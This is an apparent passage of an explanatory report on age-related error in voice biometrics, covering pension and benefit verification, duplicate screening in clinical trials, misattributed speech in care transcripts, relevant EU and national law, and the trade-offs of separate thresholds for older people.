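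When a pension office verifies people by telephone, a false rejection can delay someone's income or force them to make the journey the service was meant to spare them. The people least able to travel benefit most from the telephone check and are harmed most when it fails. A false acceptance can let a relative keep collecting a dead person's pension, which costs the pension fund money but does not harm the pensioner. A pension office therefore has good reason to choose a more lenient threshold than a bank. Research has generally emphasised keeping false acceptances low, which Hutiri and Ding trace to funding from defence, intelligence and justice agencies, whose main concern was security breaches.

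Veridas' *BBVA*, a customer case study, advertises "conversion rates of over 99%" in registration and authentication. A conversion rate usually counts people who get through in the end, so it may conceal many rejected calls. If the system wrongly rejected 20% of calls and each person could try three times, 99.2% of people would still get through, provided the attempts were independent. They probably aren't, because a person whose voice has changed since enrolment is likely to fail every time. The figure also covers all pensioners together, so it does not show whether the oldest are rejected more often. Even a small gap, such as the 0.58 percentage points between the age groups in the Alzheimer's trial, would mean about 850 more rejections in one round of checks on 147,000 people.

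Australia uses voice checks for both benefits and tax. Services Australia, which runs the benefits agency Centrelink, lets callers with a stored voiceprint skip the PIN and security questions, according to Australian Government Architecture's *Services Australia voice biometric solution*. The tax office accepts voices by telephone and in its app. It had collected 3.4 million voiceprints when Biometric Update published *Australian tax office has collected 3.4 million voiceprints as government embraces biometrics*, which reports that the system saved an average of 48 seconds per enquiry. If the system rejects a caller's voice and they have to use their PIN, they may have forgotten it after years of not needing it.

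The best-documented failure at Centrelink was a false acceptance unrelated to age. The AI Incident Database records that a Guardian journalist got into their own account using their customer number and AI-generated audio of their voice. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) describes voice cloning as one reason banks are reconsidering how they check identity. If banks respond with stricter thresholds, false rejections will rise for everyone, and in the example of groups A and B, most of the increase falls on the group with less separable scores.

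The word "voiceprint" can make matters worse for someone the system wrongly rejects. The Australian government's description of a voiceprint refers to the unique features of a person's voice, and Yang and colleagues point out that US federal law lists a "voice print" among unique biometric data. A clerk who thinks of a voice as a kind of fingerprint may treat a failed match as evidence of fraud, when a cold or new dentures could explain it. Yang and colleagues recommend limiting claims about identity to the conditions in which the system has been tested.

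### Clinical trials and care conversations

When a clinical trial uses speaker recognition to screen for duplicate participants, the consequences of the two errors are reversed, because a match suggests that someone has enrolled twice. A false acceptance can get an honest participant excluded from a treatment or accused of cheating, while a false rejection lets a duplicate through.

Duplicates are expensive. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite one study in which as many as 7.78% of patients were duplicates across sites, and another that put the loss from ineligible participants in a set of psychiatric trials at about $29.7 million. Screening for them is also much harder than verifying one caller, because the system must compare everyone with everyone else. With $n$ participants there are

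$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which makes 216,811 for the 659 people in their Alzheimer's trial. At the threshold that gives the overall EER of 3.1%, one comparison per pair would produce about 6,700 false matches. A usable system needs a far stricter threshold, several recordings per person and a human who looks at each match before anyone acts on it.

Older participants may be at greater risk in this setting, where false acceptances are the errors that harm honest people. The trial gave weak evidence that a shared threshold would cause more of these errors for people over 70.

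Transcripts of care conversations rely on diarization rather than verification, and errors cause harm by putting a sentence under the wrong name. Suppose a visiting nurse asks whether a patient has stopped taking blood pressure tablets, and the patient says, "Yes, since Sunday, they make me dizzy." If the software attributes the answer to the nurse, a summary may omit the side effect or record it as the nurse's remark. In the recordings of home nursing visits, 87 of every 1,000 words were attributed to the wrong speaker even with the best recorder.

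A caller whom a bank rejects knows it at once and can complain, but patients rarely read their transcripts, so a misattributed sentence can stay in a medical record until someone acts on it. The diarization error rate (DER) can be low even when such errors occur, because a patient's short answers barely affect it. Care providers could reduce the risk by using a separate microphone for each person, keeping the audio for a limited time so that staff can check doubtful lines, or asking the patient to confirm the summary.

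### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act distinguishes verification, a one-to-one comparison with data the person provided earlier, from identification, which looks for a person among many. Annex III lists remote biometric identification as high-risk but exempts systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a specific person is who they claim to be. This exemption would normally cover a bank's voice check. Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, calls the lack of rules on identity verification a "gaping hole".

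The exemption matters because the duties for high-risk systems are the ones that would reveal age gaps. Article 10 requires developers to use sufficiently representative training and test data and to examine them for bias. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which developers must declare in the instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people. These duties are not yet in force even for high-risk systems. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Hutiri and colleagues write that the Act puts growing pressure on developers to detect and reduce bias, but for ordinary voice verification that pressure is indirect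 at most.

Two of the other uses are less clear. Annex III also covers AI that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or withdraw them. A state pension office that stopped payments after a failed voice check might fall under that entry, though the check arguably only confirms identity. Screening a trial for duplicate participants compares one person with many, so the exemption for verification does not fit it. But the Act's remote identification category concerns people who take no active part, and trial participants knowingly record themselves.

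Data protection and accessibility law apply more directly to a rejected caller. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a voice template used to identify someone uniquely is sensitive data, and a company usually needs explicit consent to process it. Consent must be freely given, which is hard to argue if refusing means losing access to one's account. The European Accessibility Act has applied to consumer banking since June 2025 and requires identification methods that people with disabilities can perceive, operate and understand. A customer with Parkinson's disease or a removed larynx has a stronger claim under such rules than a healthy 80-year-old with a slightly unsteady voice, whose difficulty may not count as a disability.

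Equality law covers age less consistently. Toussaint and Ding list age among the grounds on which EU law prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination means a neutral rule, such as one threshold for all, that puts a protected group at a disadvantage. But the EU directive that covers age and disability applies to employment, so a bank customer has to rely mainly on national law. Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects adult customers of all ages, and Australia's Age Discrimination Act 2004 covers services and government programmes. In both countries an organisation can defend a neutral rule with a good enough justification, and preventing fraud is an obvious candidate. A claimant would also need to show the disadvantage with error rates by age at the threshold in use.

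### Separate thresholds for older people

When a shared threshold works poorly for older customers, the most direct response is to give them their own. Jain and Wang argue for this as a matter of inclusion. A shared threshold is not neutral either, because tuning it on all customers fits it mainly to the majority.

Adjusting thresholds can equalise only one kind of error between groups at a time. The table shows the options for group B in the score model when both of group A's error rates stay at 1.1%.

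| Threshold for group B | Aim | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.352 | same threshold as group A | 6.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.382 | same false acceptance rate as group A | 8.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.322 | equal errors within group B | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 0.233 | same false rejection rate as group A | 1.1% | 17.4% |

Jain and Wang's rule, which holds false acceptances constant, would reject more members of group B than the shared threshold does. Equalising false rejections to give both groups equal access would let in more than one impostor in six. No threshold satisfies equalised odds, because group B's genuine and impostor scores overlap more than group A's. Only better embeddings, more speech or a fresh enrolment can reduce that overlap.

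The objection to separate thresholds is partly one of principle. ISO uses the term "differential treatment" for a system that acts differently according to a person's demographic group. A more lenient threshold for older customers would make an account easier to break into from a particular birthday, without the customer's consent and perhaps without their knowledge. Criminals could learn which age group has the lenient threshold. An explicit age rule could also be harder for an organisation to defend in court than a uniform one.

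A lower threshold would also weaken protection for the many 75-year-olds whose voices cause no recognition problems, because people of that age differ greatly in how far their voices have aged. The Alzheimer's trial suggests that the benefit would be small.

A threshold based on the individual's own record avoids most of these objections. If a customer's scores have been falling, whatever their age, a bank could check their identity in another way and invite them to enrol again. It could also ask anyone who scores just below the threshold for a second piece of evidence, such as a code sent to their phone, rather than refuse them. This is slightly less convenient for the bank and leaves the security of other accounts unchanged. However, it works only for customers who can manage the second check, so callers would still need to be able to reach a person.
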